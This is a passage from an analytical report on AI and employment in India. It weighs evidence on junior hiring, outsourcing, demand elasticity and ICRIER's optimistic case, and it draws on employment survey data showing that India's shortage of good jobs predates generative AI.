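The best statistical evidence in the government's own documents comes from the United States. For Economic Survey 2025-26, the ministry's economists studied employment of non-supervisory workers in American professional, business and information services between March 2016 and July 2025. After allowing for wages, prices and interest rates, they found that the same growth in output came with fewer additional jobs after December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, than before. The rest of the American private sector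 showed almost no such change.

The economists say this does not prove AI was the cause. The comparison with other sectors makes a general slowdown a less likely explanation, but technology and business firms also hired unusually heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. A boom and correction confined to those firms could produce the same result.

The model also gives a positive coefficient for the period after 2022, which the economists interpret as firms hiring or moving staff to install new systems. That interpretation is doubtful. If the model measures output in logarithms, as its coefficients suggest, this coefficient is the estimated effect in an economy with almost no output. In an economy the size of America's in 2023, the weaker response to growth roughly cancels it out.

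The economists expect AI to complement workers at first and replace more of them later, once firms have exhausted the gains from helping existing staff. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also expects the period in which people and AI work best together to be brief, according to Semafor. If they are right, the mild effects so far are a poor guide to the next ten years, but the American data can't yet confirm or rule out their forecast of the timing.

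### Fewer beginners, then fewer experts

Indian IT and outsourcing companies have traditionally hired graduates who could do little useful work at first, trained them on simple tasks and promoted the better ones. AI now does many of those tasks. Nageswaran told a management conference in September 2026 that "the bottom rungs of the ladder are being sawn off", according to Free Press Journal's *Bottom Rungs Being Sawn Off* (2026). He asked where the next generation would learn judgement if AI removed this apprenticeship.

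Pokharna argues that this can make good jobs harder for new workers to get, even without mass layoffs, because companies need fewer beginners for the same output. Existing employees keep their jobs and unemployment barely moves at first, while graduates wait longer for an offer or take work that does not use their degree. Many of these graduates would be underemployed in ways that Indian surveys measure badly.

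Individual companies have little reason to prevent this. Training is expensive, a trained worker can leave for a competitor, and a company that uses AI for junior work can hire experienced staff from firms that still train people. If most companies do this, the supply of experienced staff eventually runs out. India could then have both unemployed graduates and a shortage of skilled workers, and the shortage would hold back output as well as jobs.

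There is some evidence for the fall in junior hiring, but the ministry's economists and Pokharna describe one important study very differently. In 2025, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared American occupations with high and low AI exposure. The ministry's economists cite the study as showing that job prospects differ only slightly between the two groups. Pokharna cites it as showing a measurable slowdown in the hiring of young workers in exposed occupations, which is closer to its main finding.

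The later steps are conjecture. Companies short of experienced people would have to pay more for them, and might start training beginners again. Nageswaran himself suggests that colleges could take over some of the training that employers now provide, though he said in December that people "cannot parachute themselves into mid-level jobs" without experience. Universities would struggle to give students the equivalent of several years' work with real clients, and Indian universities would have to do it for very large numbers of students.

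### What happens when IT workers stop spending

Ranjan describes India's growth as a chain that runs from a degree to a job, then to a salary and the spending it pays for. An engineer in Bengaluru hires drivers and cleaners, eats out and may buy a flat that builders construct. If AI removes the engineer's job, those workers lose a customer. The ministry's Economic Survey 2024-25 similarly warned that displaced workers would consume less, which could set back growth in an economy that relies heavily on consumption.

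When a company replaces a worker with AI, the salary it saves can become profit, pay for AI services or let the company charge less. If an Indian bank charges less, its Indian customers have more to spend on other things, which creates work. But IT and outsourcing companies sell largely to foreign clients, so much of the benefit of their lower prices goes abroad. The argument that lost salaries reduce spending and jobs in India is therefore stronger for IT exports than for most other Indian industries.

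How many jobs each IT salary supports is very uncertain. Morgan Stanley's economists cite studies that found each job in manufacturing exports created two more in fields such as transport and logistics. Those extra jobs come largely from moving goods. Software engineers' work involves moving very few goods, but they earn more than factory workers, so the ratio may not apply to them.

If it does apply, the technology industry's 5.95 million jobs support about 12 million others. Had the industry hired nobody in the year to March 2026, India would have missed out on about 400,000 jobs, including the 135,000 in the industry itself. That would be painful in Bengaluru or Hyderabad, but it is only about 7 per cent of the 5.8 million in the table. Heavy layoffs would do more damage than a hiring freeze, because people would lose salaries they already spend. Even so, reduced spending alone cannot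 turn a problem in IT into jobless growth across India.

### Foreign clients and foreign AI companies

AI also reduces how much a foreign client saves by using Indian workers. A task that takes 100 hours might cost $50 an hour in the United States and $15 in India, so sending it to India would save $3,500. If AI cuts the work to 10 hours in both countries, the Indian worker is still 70 per cent cheaper, but the saving falls to $350, which may not be enough to justify managing a team on the other side of the world.

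In the 2025-26 Survey, the ministry's economists warned that foreign firms that used to rely on India for most of their work "may no longer need to do so", and that this could hollow out the industry if it failed to adapt. The illustrative example above assumes that clients want the same amount of work as before. They might instead send larger projects to India, or ask Indian firms to run the AI for them. But even if India keeps the contracts, it may need far fewer people to carry them out.

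India may also lose spending to foreign AI companies, because when an Indian firm replaces a salary with a foreign subscription, part of the money leaves the country. Nageswaran said in November 2025 that the computing capacity needed to train large models was mostly in the United States and China, and that cheap subscriptions would spread foreign AI quickly in India, according to The Hans India. His main concern was that foreign companies would capture Indian data.

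Suppose a company earns 100 rupees and divides all of it between wages and profit. It then replaces some staff with a foreign AI service that costs 10 rupees. If its revenue stays the same, it adds only 90 rupees to India's GDP, because GDP leaves out services bought from abroad. Replacing workers with foreign AI would reduce India's output as well as its employment unless the technology brought in more sales. That outcome is closer to slower growth than to rapid growth without jobs.

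India's payments for foreign AI are probably modest for now. If its technology industry spent 1 per cent of its revenue, which is about $315 billion, on foreign AI, that would be about $3 billion a year, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of GDP. Spending by banks, retailers and the government could make the total much larger. But higher payments abroad would tend to weaken the rupee and make Indian exports cheaper, which would offset some of the loss.

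### Robots and the route through factories

South Korea, Taiwan and China moved many farm workers into factories that made clothes, toys and electronics for export. India has done much less of this, and Nageswaran wants manufacturing to make up a larger share of GDP. He also says India must develop while facing AI and robotics, which some of today's rich countries never had to do, according to Free Press Journal's *India Must Create 8 Million Jobs Annually To Meet 2047 Growth Vision* (2025). China's dominance of manufacturing makes that development even harder.

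Companies moved simple factory work to poor countries because wages there were low. A robot costs about the same anywhere, so a company that uses robots has more reason to stay close to its customers or suppliers. India has few such factories, so it would lose few existing jobs this way, but it would miss out on jobs in factories that companies would otherwise have built there.

In *The hidden cost of India's AI boom*, Datta (2026) connects this directly to ageing. Industrial countries with shrinking workforces turned to robots to replace missing workers, and some companies developing the next generation of robots are collecting training data in India. Technicians at a textile factory in Nagpur wear devices that record their work, and women who pack goods at a factory in Tamil Nadu wear smart glasses that film their hands.

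Machines that solve a labour shortage in Japan could therefore compete with the Indian workers who helped to train them. Datta also cites a Bank of America projection that humanoid robots will replace 20 per cent of industrial workers and 50 per cent of service workers by 2060. That is a guess about machines hardly anyone uses yet, and most of the period it covers comes after the decade when India needs jobs most urgently. Factories worldwide have about 162 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, so people still do most factory work. The argument about robots is the most speculative part of the case against AI, but the consequences for India would be serious if it proved right.

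### Why demand might not keep up

Greater productivity usually leads to more output, because firms can cut prices or pay their workers and owners more. Nageswaran and others give several reasons why this might work poorly in India, one of which is weak world trade. Nageswaran said in April 2025 that exports had contributed 40 per cent of India's GDP growth in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and 20 per cent in the next decade, and might contribute even less in the current decade. He wrote in his preface that India's export growth has followed world trade closely. More efficient Indian firms may therefore struggle to find enough buyers abroad.

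Another reason is that the gains may go mainly to the owners of companies. Owners tend to be rich and save more of any extra income than workers do, which can weaken demand. Nageswaran has asked who will gain from higher productivity, and in September 2026 he urged private companies to invest, hire and pay fairly, according to Business Today's *Private sector must invest, must hire and compensate fairly* (2026). He asks for investment as well as wages because higher profits need not weaken demand if companies invest them in new offices and factories.

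Price cuts matter just as much. In the 2024-25 Survey, the ministry's economists estimated that a 1 per cent fall in the price of Indian business services, which include IT, raises demand by about 1.08 per cent. If productivity rises by 10 per cent and firms pass on the whole saving, demand grows by slightly more than 10 per cent and employment rises slightly. If firms pass on only half, demand grows by about 5 per cent and employment falls by about 4 per cent. The economists thought a few large telecoms companies might keep the savings as profit. Demand for telecoms also responds far less to price.

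New jobs could also arrive late. Wages in Britain stagnated for decades during the Industrial Revolution while output rose, a period historians call Engels' pause. Prokerala's *AI is a game-changer, but fallout for job market needs deft handling* (2026) reports an argument that AI could cause a modern version. Rediff's *CEA Nageswaran Warns AI Transition Could Cause Significant Job Pain* (2026) reports that Nageswaran drew on the same history in December and said new jobs might not make up for losses in the short term. A delay of even five years would cover the late 2020s, when India will probably need more additional jobs each year than in the mid-2030s.

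Recent growth gives little support to these worries about demand, though they are plausible. Nageswaran said in April 2025 that sustaining growth of 8 per cent would be "a very tall order", and that 6.5 per cent would be a good result over a decade or two. GDP has since grown at nearly 8 per cent. The urban employment rate has fallen slightly, as it might if city firms were growing without hiring enough people, but the fall is small enough to be sampling error. Nageswaran says he cannot tell how much of the hiring slowdown even in IT is due to AI.

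## The case that AI will create more work in India than it removes

Optimists agree with Nageswaran that AI lets firms do the same work with fewer people, but they expect output to grow so much that firms hire more people overall. They argue that cheaper products attract more buyers, and that people spend the money they save on other things. They also expect new kinds of work to appear, and AI to give farmers, nurses, teachers and small firms expertise that poor countries lack.

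The fullest Indian version of this argument is *AI and Jobs* (Mishra, Kedia and colleagues, 2026), from ICRIER, an economics research institute in Delhi. It argues that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies, which destroyed particular jobs but eventually created more. OpenAI supported the study and OpenAI staff helped conceive it, so its reasoning deserves scrutiny. The World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026: Adopting AI for Growth* presents widespread AI use as a promising way to create more and better jobs through higher productivity, exports and better public services.

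The Indian government is more cautious. NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, expects AI to remove some technology jobs and create others that require retraining, according to Mishra and colleagues. Nageswaran has said that AI could help create jobs on a mass scale, but only if governments direct it toward that goal.

### ICRIER's account of how hiring recovers

Mishra and colleagues distinguish between a company's profit centres, such as software development, which bring in revenue, and its cost centres, such as human resources and legal work. AI raises productivity in both. At first the company has no more customers than before, so it cuts staff in its cost centres and keeps its developers. Lower prices then attract more customers, so it hires more developers. Eventually the company grows enough to need more staff in its cost centres too.

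Mishra and colleagues' survey of Indian IT firms found slower hiring but no mass job losses. It covers only the start of this process, and the recovery is a prediction from standard economic theory. They also acknowledge that firms may be using AI most in work that was already growing, which would make AI look better for employment than it is.

Their theory is less reassuring for outsourcing than they suggest, because much of that industry is a cost centre for its clients. A call centre in Pune earns revenue for its Indian owner but is an expense for the American bank that hires it. If companies cut cost centres first, the bank may cancel the Pune contract before it cuts the staff who bring in its own revenue.

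### When cheaper software creates jobs

Higher productivity can raise employment in an industry if customers respond to lower prices by buying much more, as del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI and jobs*, a review of the research. For this to happen, demand usually has to rise by a larger percentage than the price falls.

Suppose an Indian software company has 1,000 workers and completes 100 projects a year. AI then cuts both the labour and the cost of each project by 20 per cent, and the company passes the whole saving on to its clients. Each project now needs 8 workers instead of 10.

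| Response to a 20% lower price | Projects | Workers needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra demand | 100 | 800 | −20% |
| Weak demand (up 10%) | 110 | 880 | −12% |
| Just enough demand (up 25%) | 125 | 1,000 | None |
| Strong demand (up 40%) | 140 | 1,120 | +12% |

To employ 1,000 people at 8 workers per project, the company needs 125 projects, up from 100, so demand has to rise by 25 per cent. The finance ministry estimates that demand rises by 1.08 per cent for each 1 per cent cut in price. Compounded over a 20 per cent price cut, that means about 27 per cent more demand and 2 per cent more jobs. If the true figure is slightly lower than the estimate, at less than 1 per cent, jobs would fall.

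The example also favours the optimistic case, because it assumes that all of the company's costs fall as fast as its labour. Mishra and colleagues found that wages were about half of revenue at some 750 Indian IT firms. If AI saves only labour, a company whose wages are half its costs has to cut the labour in each project by 40 per cent to lower its price by 20 per cent. Demand must then rise by about 67 per cent to keep everyone employed, and with the "strong" response in the table the workforce would shrink to 840. A company with fewer staff also needs less office space and fewer managers, so the rise in demand needed is probably somewhere between 25 and 67 per cent.

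Clients must also receive the saving. Mishra and colleagues note that a monopoly could keep it as profit. Indian software firms compete strongly with each other, but they depend on a few foreign companies for the most advanced AI models. If those companies raised their prices, they could take some of the saving before it reached clients.

### Why an exporter may find it easier

An exporter with a small share of a large market can grow by taking customers from its competitors. If Indian companies supply 10 per cent of a world market, they can sell 25 per cent more by winning another 2.5 per cent of it, even if the market does not grow. Indian telecoms companies, by contrast, already carry almost all of the country's calls, so they could sell 25 per cent more only if Indians used their phones that much more.

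AI will win India a larger share of the world's software work only if Indian prices fall relative to everyone else's. Companies in the Philippines and Poland can buy the same AI, and so can a client that would rather do the work itself. If costs fall by 20 per cent everywhere, India's share stays the same and the number of jobs there depends on how much more software the world wants. To gain share, Indian firms would have to use AI better than their competitors or combine it with cheaper skilled labour.

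The World Bank finds that since ChatGPT's release, South Asian suppliers have gained American customers faster in sectors more exposed to AI. This counts against the fear that AI will mainly send outsourced work back to rich countries, according to Free Press Journal's *World Bank Raises India GDP Growth Forecast To 7.1% For FY27*. But the Bank counted business relationships rather than workers, and a supplier can serve a new client with fewer people.

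In a presentation in Tokyo in February, the World Bank (2026) described that problem. As outsourcing firms rapidly adopted AI, exports surged, but younger workers with upper-middling skills lost jobs. AI may not have caused either change, and other workers may have gained. Still, the surge in exports did not protect these younger workers, whom the optimists most need to reassure. The Bank's economists were gloomier in the *South Asia Economic Update, April 2026* (World Bank, 2026), writing that job creation was becoming harder as prospects eroded in work exposed to AI.

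### Spending on other things, and new occupations

An industry that sheds workers can still create jobs elsewhere. If AI makes insurance cheaper for a family in Jaipur, the family can spend the savings on tuition, restaurant meals or home repairs, all of which take a lot of labour. Businesses can also expand. Franziska Ohnsorge, the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, said in April 2026 that governments should remove obstacles to AI so that firms could use it productively and create more jobs, according to Deccan Herald.

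Software exporters may find it easier to win enough new customers, but most of the savings from their lower prices go to customers abroad. An Indian insurer can't easily sell 25 per cent more insurance, but if it cuts prices, its customers will spend the savings in India.

New occupations are harder to assess. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues agree that new occupations can offset lost jobs, but know of no academic work that systematically tries to predict them. Mishra and colleagues argue that their survey probably underestimates job creation, because it covers only existing firms and many future employers are still "taking shape in classrooms and garages". That is reasonable, though the survey also leaves out firms that have already closed. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many jobs new occupations will add in India, so a forecast that depends on them largely assumes that past experience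 will repeat.

### Expertise where there are too few experts

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues mainly that AI can provide expertise where experts are scarce, without replacing workers. Of the optimists' arguments, this one applies most clearly to poor countries. AI that examines medical scans might take work from a specialist in London, but in an Indian district that has no specialist, it lets a nurse offer a test that patients could not get before. Training enough doctors, teachers and farm advisers could take generations, and the Bank thinks AI could provide some of their knowledge within a decade.

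This case draws on several Indian examples. In Telangana, an AI weather forecasting system led some small farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms, while others saved as much as $560 each. An AI tool developed with India's tuberculosis programme analyses the sound of people's coughs and correctly flagged nine in ten people in screening. A farm advice service in Odisha that now uses AI has grown from about 3 million farmers in 2022 to more than 7 million, according to IANS's *Agriculture to health, India reaps AI gains* (2026). Teachers can use AI to plan lessons and match exercises to each pupil's level, and small shopkeepers can get business advice by phone.

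None of these results measures the number of jobs created. A farmer who saves $560 might hire a labourer or spend the money in the village, but might equally need less help. A nurse who can do more makes it cheaper to open a clinic, but the state still has to fund her salary. The World Bank concedes that definitive evidence of AI creating more and better jobs is hard to find.

These tools may do more to improve the quality of work than to increase the number of jobs. *South Asia Facing Acute Job-Creation Challenge* (Sangeetha G, 2026) reports that farm jobs in South Asia are typically less than half as productive as the average job. Even a modest rise in what farmers and shopkeepers earn would reach far more people than the whole technology industry employs. Higher earnings would reduce underemployment without changing the employment rate.

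### What earlier industrial revolutions show

Mishra and colleagues point out that steam engines, power looms, electricity, cars and the internet did not cause permanent mass unemployment. Farm workers and weavers lost their livelihoods, but over several generations their descendants found work in factories, offices and shops, and earned far more. Anyone who predicts that AI will permanently reduce employment has to explain why it differs from all these earlier technologies.

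Mishra and colleagues accept that AI differs in some ways from earlier technologies. It takes on non-routine mental work and is spreading unusually fast. When machines replaced physical labour, people could move into work that required thinking. It is less obvious where they would go if machines did much of the thinking too. A few past technological revolutions are useful evidence, but they can't settle whether AI will create more work than it removes.

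The new jobs also often appeared in a different country from the lost ones. Power looms created work in Lancashire, while cheap British cloth took much of the market from India's hand spinners and weavers. The World Bank writes that countries without the necessary infrastructure, skills and institutions gained less from past technologies and suffered the most disruption.

Workers could wait decades for the gains. British wages grew little from roughly 1790 to 1840, a period known as Engels' pause. War and rapid population growth held wages down along with machines, but the episode shows that output can grow for most of a working life before ordinary workers see much benefit.

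New technologies now reach poor countries much sooner. The World Bank puts the delay at about 80 years for the steam engine, 40 for electricity and 20 for the internet, whereas middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months. Learning to use a technology well takes longer. Factories had to change their layouts before electricity made them much more productive, and offices took years to reorganise around computers. Faster adoption might therefore create new jobs sooner, or it might only speed up job losses while the gains still depend on slow changes in how firms work.

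### Can India wait?

India could suffer badly even if the optimists are right about the long run. Suppose extra productivity with no extra output reduces employment growth from 1.3 to 0.3 per cent a year for five years, and then demand catches up and employment grows by 2.3 per cent a year for the next five.

In 2036 India would have about 659 million people at work, almost exactly as many as without AI. But in 2031 it would have about 30 million fewer than without AI, and over the decade Indians would lose around 150 million years of work, on and off farms. Someone who left college in 2027 might spend most of their twenties without a proper job, and employers hiring in 2034 may prefer new graduates to them.

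Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that most economic models compare the economy before a new technology with the economy after everyone has adjusted, so they leave out the unemployment and mismatched skills in between.

A five-year delay would use up a third to a half of the time Nageswaran gives India to benefit from its young population. The World Bank expects the working-age share of South Asia's population to peak around 2034 and the region to count as "aged" by 2049. Pension coverage is among the lowest in the world. If today's young people earn and save little in the next ten years, they will reach old age with little to live on, and growth after that will come too late for many of them.

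The World Bank argues that India should adopt AI faster. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that AI had thrown developing economies a lifeline but that "they must hurry", according to IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026). A good reason to do so is that foreign clients could use AI to replace Indian workers even if Indian firms avoided it, and India would then lose the jobs without gaining the productivity.

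The Bank's survey found that 23.4 per cent of formal Indian firms used AI, compared with 42.7 per cent in the United States. Only 3.5 per cent of Indian firms paid for it, against 23.1 per cent of American firms, and nearly three-quarters of Indian firms expected little or no productivity gain from it over the next three years, according to Free Press Journal. Slow adoption protects most Indian workers from replacement for now, but it also delays the lower prices and higher incomes that optimists are counting on. It protects outsourcing workers less, because their jobs depend partly on how fast American clients adopt AI.

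AI use in India is rising quickly, from almost nothing in mid-2024. But unreliable electricity, slow broadband and gaps in adult literacy still hold firms back across South Asia, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. Governments have been trying to fix these problems for decades, and the Bank's optimism depends on them succeeding.

### General AI and humanoid robots

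Mishra and colleagues say employment could turn out differently than they expect if firms adopt AI exceptionally fast. They also say they would need to reconsider many of their conclusions if generative AI changed dramatically, or if firms made large-scale use of humanoid robots or artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.

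Such systems would weaken every part of the optimists' case. If AI cut the labour in a software project by 80 per cent instead of 20, demand would have to grow fivefold to keep the same number of people employed. AI could also do much of the new work, so new tasks would no longer mean new jobs. Humanoid robots would threaten the cooking, cleaning and building work that people might otherwise spend their savings on.

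ICRIER's interviewers finished their survey in January 2026, and AI models have become considerably more capable since then. They now carry out long, complex tasks with little supervision and do original research. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how today's models will affect software jobs, and even weaker evidence of how the models of 2030 will.

The caveat about robots matters less so far, because hardly any firms use humanoids. The optimists' argument still largely holds for most Indian workers, who do physical work or deal with customers in person. It is weakest for graduates who hope to write software or answer foreign customers. Even if cheaper software creates plenty of work for drivers, cooks and builders, few of those graduates would see that work as a replacement for the jobs they trained for.

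## The case that India's shortage of good jobs is older than AI

Many economists who study Indian employment think this argument gives AI too much weight, and that India would be short of good jobs even without generative AI. India struggled to turn growth into good jobs for decades before ChatGPT. Output grew fastest in industries that used a lot of machinery or a small number of highly educated people, and too few workers moved from farms to factories.

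Bajoria of Bank of America said in July 2026 that the challenge was "really of underemployment". He said of AI, "I don't think it's an existential problem, but it could become one" if India failed to respond, according to *India's Job Creation Challenge*. Ranade (2026), in *India Has A Future With Plenty Of Work, But Fewer Jobs*, makes a similar case, citing graduates' pay, the rush for government posts and workers' return to farming. *India jobs crisis*, eGrow Foundation's article on the book *India Out of Work* by the economists Santosh Mehrotra and Jajati Keshari Parida, blames the shortage of good jobs on the kind of growth India has had and says too few productive firms are hiring.

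In an interview, The Core's *Why India’s Employment Puzzle Resists Solutions with Amit Basole*, the economist Amit Basole distinguishes the shortage of jobs that graduates want, which is fairly recent, from low productivity and low wages, which go back much further. AI mainly threatens graduates' jobs, so people worried about farm labourers and people worried about engineers can reasonably disagree about how much it matters.

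### Employment elasticity since the 1970s

Before 2017 the government ran its large employment surveys only about once every five years, and each new one could change the debate. Misra and Suresh (2014) calculated employment elasticities from these surveys in *Estimating Employment Elasticity of Growth for the Indian Economy*, a Reserve Bank of India paper. The last row of the table uses growth rates from the *India Employment Report 2024*, by the Institute for Human Development (IHD) in Delhi. Every figure covers all work, including farming, on the annual measure.

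| Period | Elasticity | Output growth a year | Employment growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972-73 to 1977-78 | 0.57 | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| 1977-78 to 1983 | 0.54 | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| 1983 to 1987-88 | 0.42 | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| 1987-88 to 1993-94 | 0.43 | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| 1993-94 to 1999-2000 | 0.15 | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| 1999-2000 to 2004-05 | 0.50 | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| 2004-05 to 2009-10 | 0.01 | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| 2009-10 to 2011-12 | 0.18 | 7.4% | 1.4% |
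| 2012 to 2019 | about 0 | 6.7% | 0.01% |

The 2009-10 survey caused particular alarm. India's economy had grown by 8.7 per cent a year for five years, but total employment had risen by only 2.7 million. Manufacturing had lost 7.2 million workers, almost 13 per cent of its workforce, over the same period (Goswami 2014, *India's Quest for Jobs*).

Misra and Suresh estimate that India's employment elasticity from 1993-94 to 2011-12 was 0.18, or 0.20 using a regression. The two most recent figures, 0.2 and 0.38, are no lower, so they show no sign that AI has already weakened the link between growth and total employment.

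But elasticity is a poor guide to whether people are getting better work. In the apparently job-rich years from 1999-2000 to 2004-05, farm employment grew faster than farm output. In The Wire's *The Modi Government’s Narrative Building on Jobs*, Mehrotra puts the rise in farm employment at 22 million and says real wages stagnated. In the next five years, which look almost jobless, 15.7 million people left farming and non-farm employment rose by about 18 million, even though factories were cutting staff. Many rural girls and young women also stayed in education instead of working, which lowered employment for a good reason.

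East Asia's employment elasticity was only 0.1 to 0.2 between 1992 and 2008, when its economy grew by 7 to 10 per cent a year, according to International Labour Organization estimates that Misra and Suresh reproduce. Few would call that a failure, because workers were moving into more productive jobs. In India, many who left farming became construction labourers. Construction's share of all workers rose from 4.5 per cent in 1999-2000 to 10.6 per cent in 2011-12, while industry's share rose only from 11.9 to 13.6 per cent.

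### Why factories hired so few people

Manufacturing output grew by 7.5 per cent a year from 2000 to 2019, while manufacturing employment grew by 1.7 per cent, according to IHD. Firms bought more machinery per worker, and industry and services needed more skilled workers, but most workers seeking better jobs than farming had little education. Misra and Suresh found an employment elasticity of 0.06 in finance and real estate between 1999-2000 and 2011-12, compared with 0.33 in manufacturing and about 1 in construction.

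Sengupta contrasts this with China, which grew by building export factories with foreign investment and technology. Within India, 13 cities accounted for more than half of the growth, according to the Isaac Centre for Public Policy's *India at Work*, so people in much of the country had to migrate to benefit.

Economists disagree about the cause of the shortage. Ghosh and Roy Bardhan (2025), in *Growth in India*, blame the state's early preference for heavy industry and rigid labour laws. Goswami thinks critics exaggerate the effect of the labour laws, because about 90 per cent of workers were in small or unregistered businesses that the laws did not reach. He gives more weight to the difficulty of acquiring land and to stalled road and telecoms projects. Mehrotra blames later shocks, including the withdrawal of most banknotes in 2016, a new sales tax and the Covid lockdown. All of these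 came before firms could use generative AI.

### Where the 104 million jobs came from

The July 2026 ICPP study, by four researchers at Ashoka University, gives the most detailed account of recent job growth. It compares seven rounds of the PLFS, from 2018-19 to 2025, using the weekly measure for people aged 15 to 59.

| Sector | Jobs added, 2018-19 to 2025 | Of which wage work |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | about 42 million | almost none |
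| Services | 33 million | about 19 million |
| Manufacturing, mining and utilities | 16 million | 9–10 million |
| Construction | 12 million | 9–10 million |
| All non-farm work | 62 million | 38 million |
| All work | 104 million | about 38 million |

Farming added more workers than any other sector, and nearly all of these additional workers were self-employed, a group that includes unpaid family workers. The share of working-age people who work in farming rose by 3.8 percentage points, to 21.7 per cent. This share normally falls as countries grow richer, and India's had been falling until 2019.

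The other 24 million non-farm jobs were also self-employment. Some of the self-employed run good businesses, but only 7.3 per cent of those outside farming employ anyone. About three-quarters work on their own account and earn an average of 427 rupees a day after adjusting for inflation, while those who employ others average 961 rupees.

These counts are approximate because, like the official totals, they depend on population projections, which date from 2019 because India's latest census was in 2011. The survey's redesign in 2025 may also affect the comparison. The increase also looks larger because of the starting year, when unemployment had just reached what Mehrotra describes as a 45-year high. Errors in the population projections would change every sector's total by a similar proportion, so they can't explain why the farming total grew so much.

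### Low-skill work and the missing middle

Among wage workers outside farming, low-skill occupations added almost 21 million people, while medium-skill and high-skill occupations added 8.5 to 9 million each. Mining and construction labourers accounted for 14.8 million of the low-skill increase, and cleaners, kitchen helpers and similar workers for another 4.7 million. The high-skill increase included 2.7 million business, finance and sales professionals and 2.4 million software, database and network professionals.

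ICPP researchers ranked about 70 occupations by their workers' education or pay in 2018-19, then measured how each occupation's share of workers had changed. The shares rose most at the bottom of the ranking, rose somewhat at the top, and hardly changed in between. ICPP calls this weak growth in between a "missing middle".

The phrase is a little too strong, because medium-skill jobs did grow in number. The five fastest-growing medium-skill occupations added more than 9 million people, slightly more than the five fastest-growing high-skill ones. The medium-skill group includes nurses, clerks, electricians and factory supervisors, but its biggest gain, 2.9 million, was in protective services such as security guards and police. Medium-skill jobs still grew too slowly to employ the rapidly growing number of people who have finished school.

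Skilled manual work for an employer did even worse. Labourers, cleaners and others in elementary occupations added about 23 million people, nearly all in wage work. That is more than the increase in low-skill wage work as a whole, so wage work for craft workers and machine operators grew little or not at all.

The figures for self-employed workers are less reliable. The number of self-employed managers fell by about 18 million, while the number of self-employed service and sales workers rose by about the same amount. ICPP suspects that the survey began to classify small shopkeepers differently after 2021, which seems much more likely than a real fall in the number of managers.

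### Pay and the falling return to education

ICPP also measured median daily pay after inflation, which is a useful check on demand for workers. If employers are competing for workers in an occupation, employment and pay should both rise.

| Wage workers outside farming | Jobs added | Change in median real daily pay |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 4.8 million | +22.6% |
| Technicians and associate professionals | 3.0 million | −20% |
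| Service and sales workers | 6.4 million | +8.2% |
| Elementary occupations | about 23 million | about +8% |

Only professionals did well on both measures. Their median pay rose from 758 to 929 rupees a day. Median pay for service and sales workers rose from 303 to 328 rupees, or about 1 per cent a year. Pay for labourers and cleaners also rose slowly even though their numbers grew greatly, so the supply of willing workers probably grew nearly as fast as demand.

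The fall in technicians' pay is harder to explain. ICPP suggests that AI and other technologies may have reduced demand for technicians, but their numbers rose by 3 million, and for most of the period companies did not yet use generative AI widely. A large intake of junior staff could lower the median without anyone taking a pay cut. The survey also changed its occupational codes partway through, which makes such a large fall look doubtful.

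The return to education fell too. ICPP compared wage workers' pay with that of workers who had not completed eighth grade, adjusting for age, gender and industry. Between 2018-19 and 2025, the premium for finishing twelfth grade fell by 9 percentage points, and the premium for a college degree or diploma fell by 4. The number of educated workers may have grown faster than the number of suitable jobs, or employers may have come to value their qualifications less. Because the comparison adjusts for industry, it leaves out what graduates gain by moving into a better-paid industry, such as from construction into banking.

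### India met its job target and people still complained

ICPP's 62 million additional non-farm jobs average roughly 9 million a year, more than the government's target of nearly 8 million. Non-farm employment grew by about 3.4 per cent a year. If that growth rate continued until 2036, India could employ all its new entrants at today's participation rate and move almost a tenth of its workers out of farming.

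Yet few people in India acted as if the problem was over. In August 2026, after a leaked exam paper led to student protests, Ranade described the competitive exams for government jobs as a national waiting room. Young people spend years preparing for exams with a success rate of perhaps one or two per cent, because government jobs pay far better and are more secure than most private ones.

Much of this frustration comes from the kinds of jobs created. Only 38 million of the 62 million new jobs were wage jobs, or about 5.4 million a year. High-skill wage jobs grew by only about 1.3 million a year, while Ranade puts the number of new graduates at roughly 5 million a year between 2004 and 2023. Some graduates replace people who retire and others do not look for work, so the shortage is smaller than these figures suggest. But even Ranade's broader count, which covers graduates in any kind of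 work, rose by only 2.8 million a year.

The Wire's *Nearly 40% of Indian Graduates Under the Age of 25 Are Unemployed* reports that 11 million of India's 63 million graduates aged 20 to 29 were unemployed by 2023. Ranade writes that average monthly earnings of young male graduates also fell during 12 years of rapid growth, from about 21,800 rupees in 2011 to 19,573 in 2023, a drop of about 10 per cent. Ranade describes this as the fall before inflation, but the figures may already allow for it, because otherwise the graduates' purchasing power would have roughly halved, which is hard to believe.

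A target that includes every non-farm job counts a day labourer's work the same as a salaried nurse's. India could therefore meet its target every year until 2036 and still leave most of its graduates without the jobs they hoped for.

### Are more women really working?

If the employment rate had stayed at its 2018-19 level, population growth would have added about 24 million of ICPP's 104 million jobs. The other 80 million came from the rise in the rate, largely because many more women reported working, so any reading of the total depends heavily on how one interprets that increase.

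*Female Labour Force Participation Rate* (Ravi and Kapoor, 2024), a paper for the prime minister's economic advisers, describes a significant resurgence in women's participation, especially in rural areas, and treats it as a sign of economic empowerment. IHD is more sceptical. It notes that participation rose during economic distress, both before and during the pandemic, and that nearly two-thirds of the additional workers after 2019 were self-employed, among whom unpaid women were the largest group.

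Others suspect that the rise in women's employment reflects how the survey counts work. In The India Forum's *The Rise in Female Labour and Work Force Participation Rates* (2025), the economists Avanindra Nath Thakur and Priyanshi Chaudhary point to new instructions for interviewers in 2023-24, which counted a woman as self-employed if she mainly kept house but regularly gathered firewood or vegetables for an hour or two. The number of women recorded as combining housework with such gathering fell by nearly 20 million that year, while the number of women at work rose by nearly 18 million.

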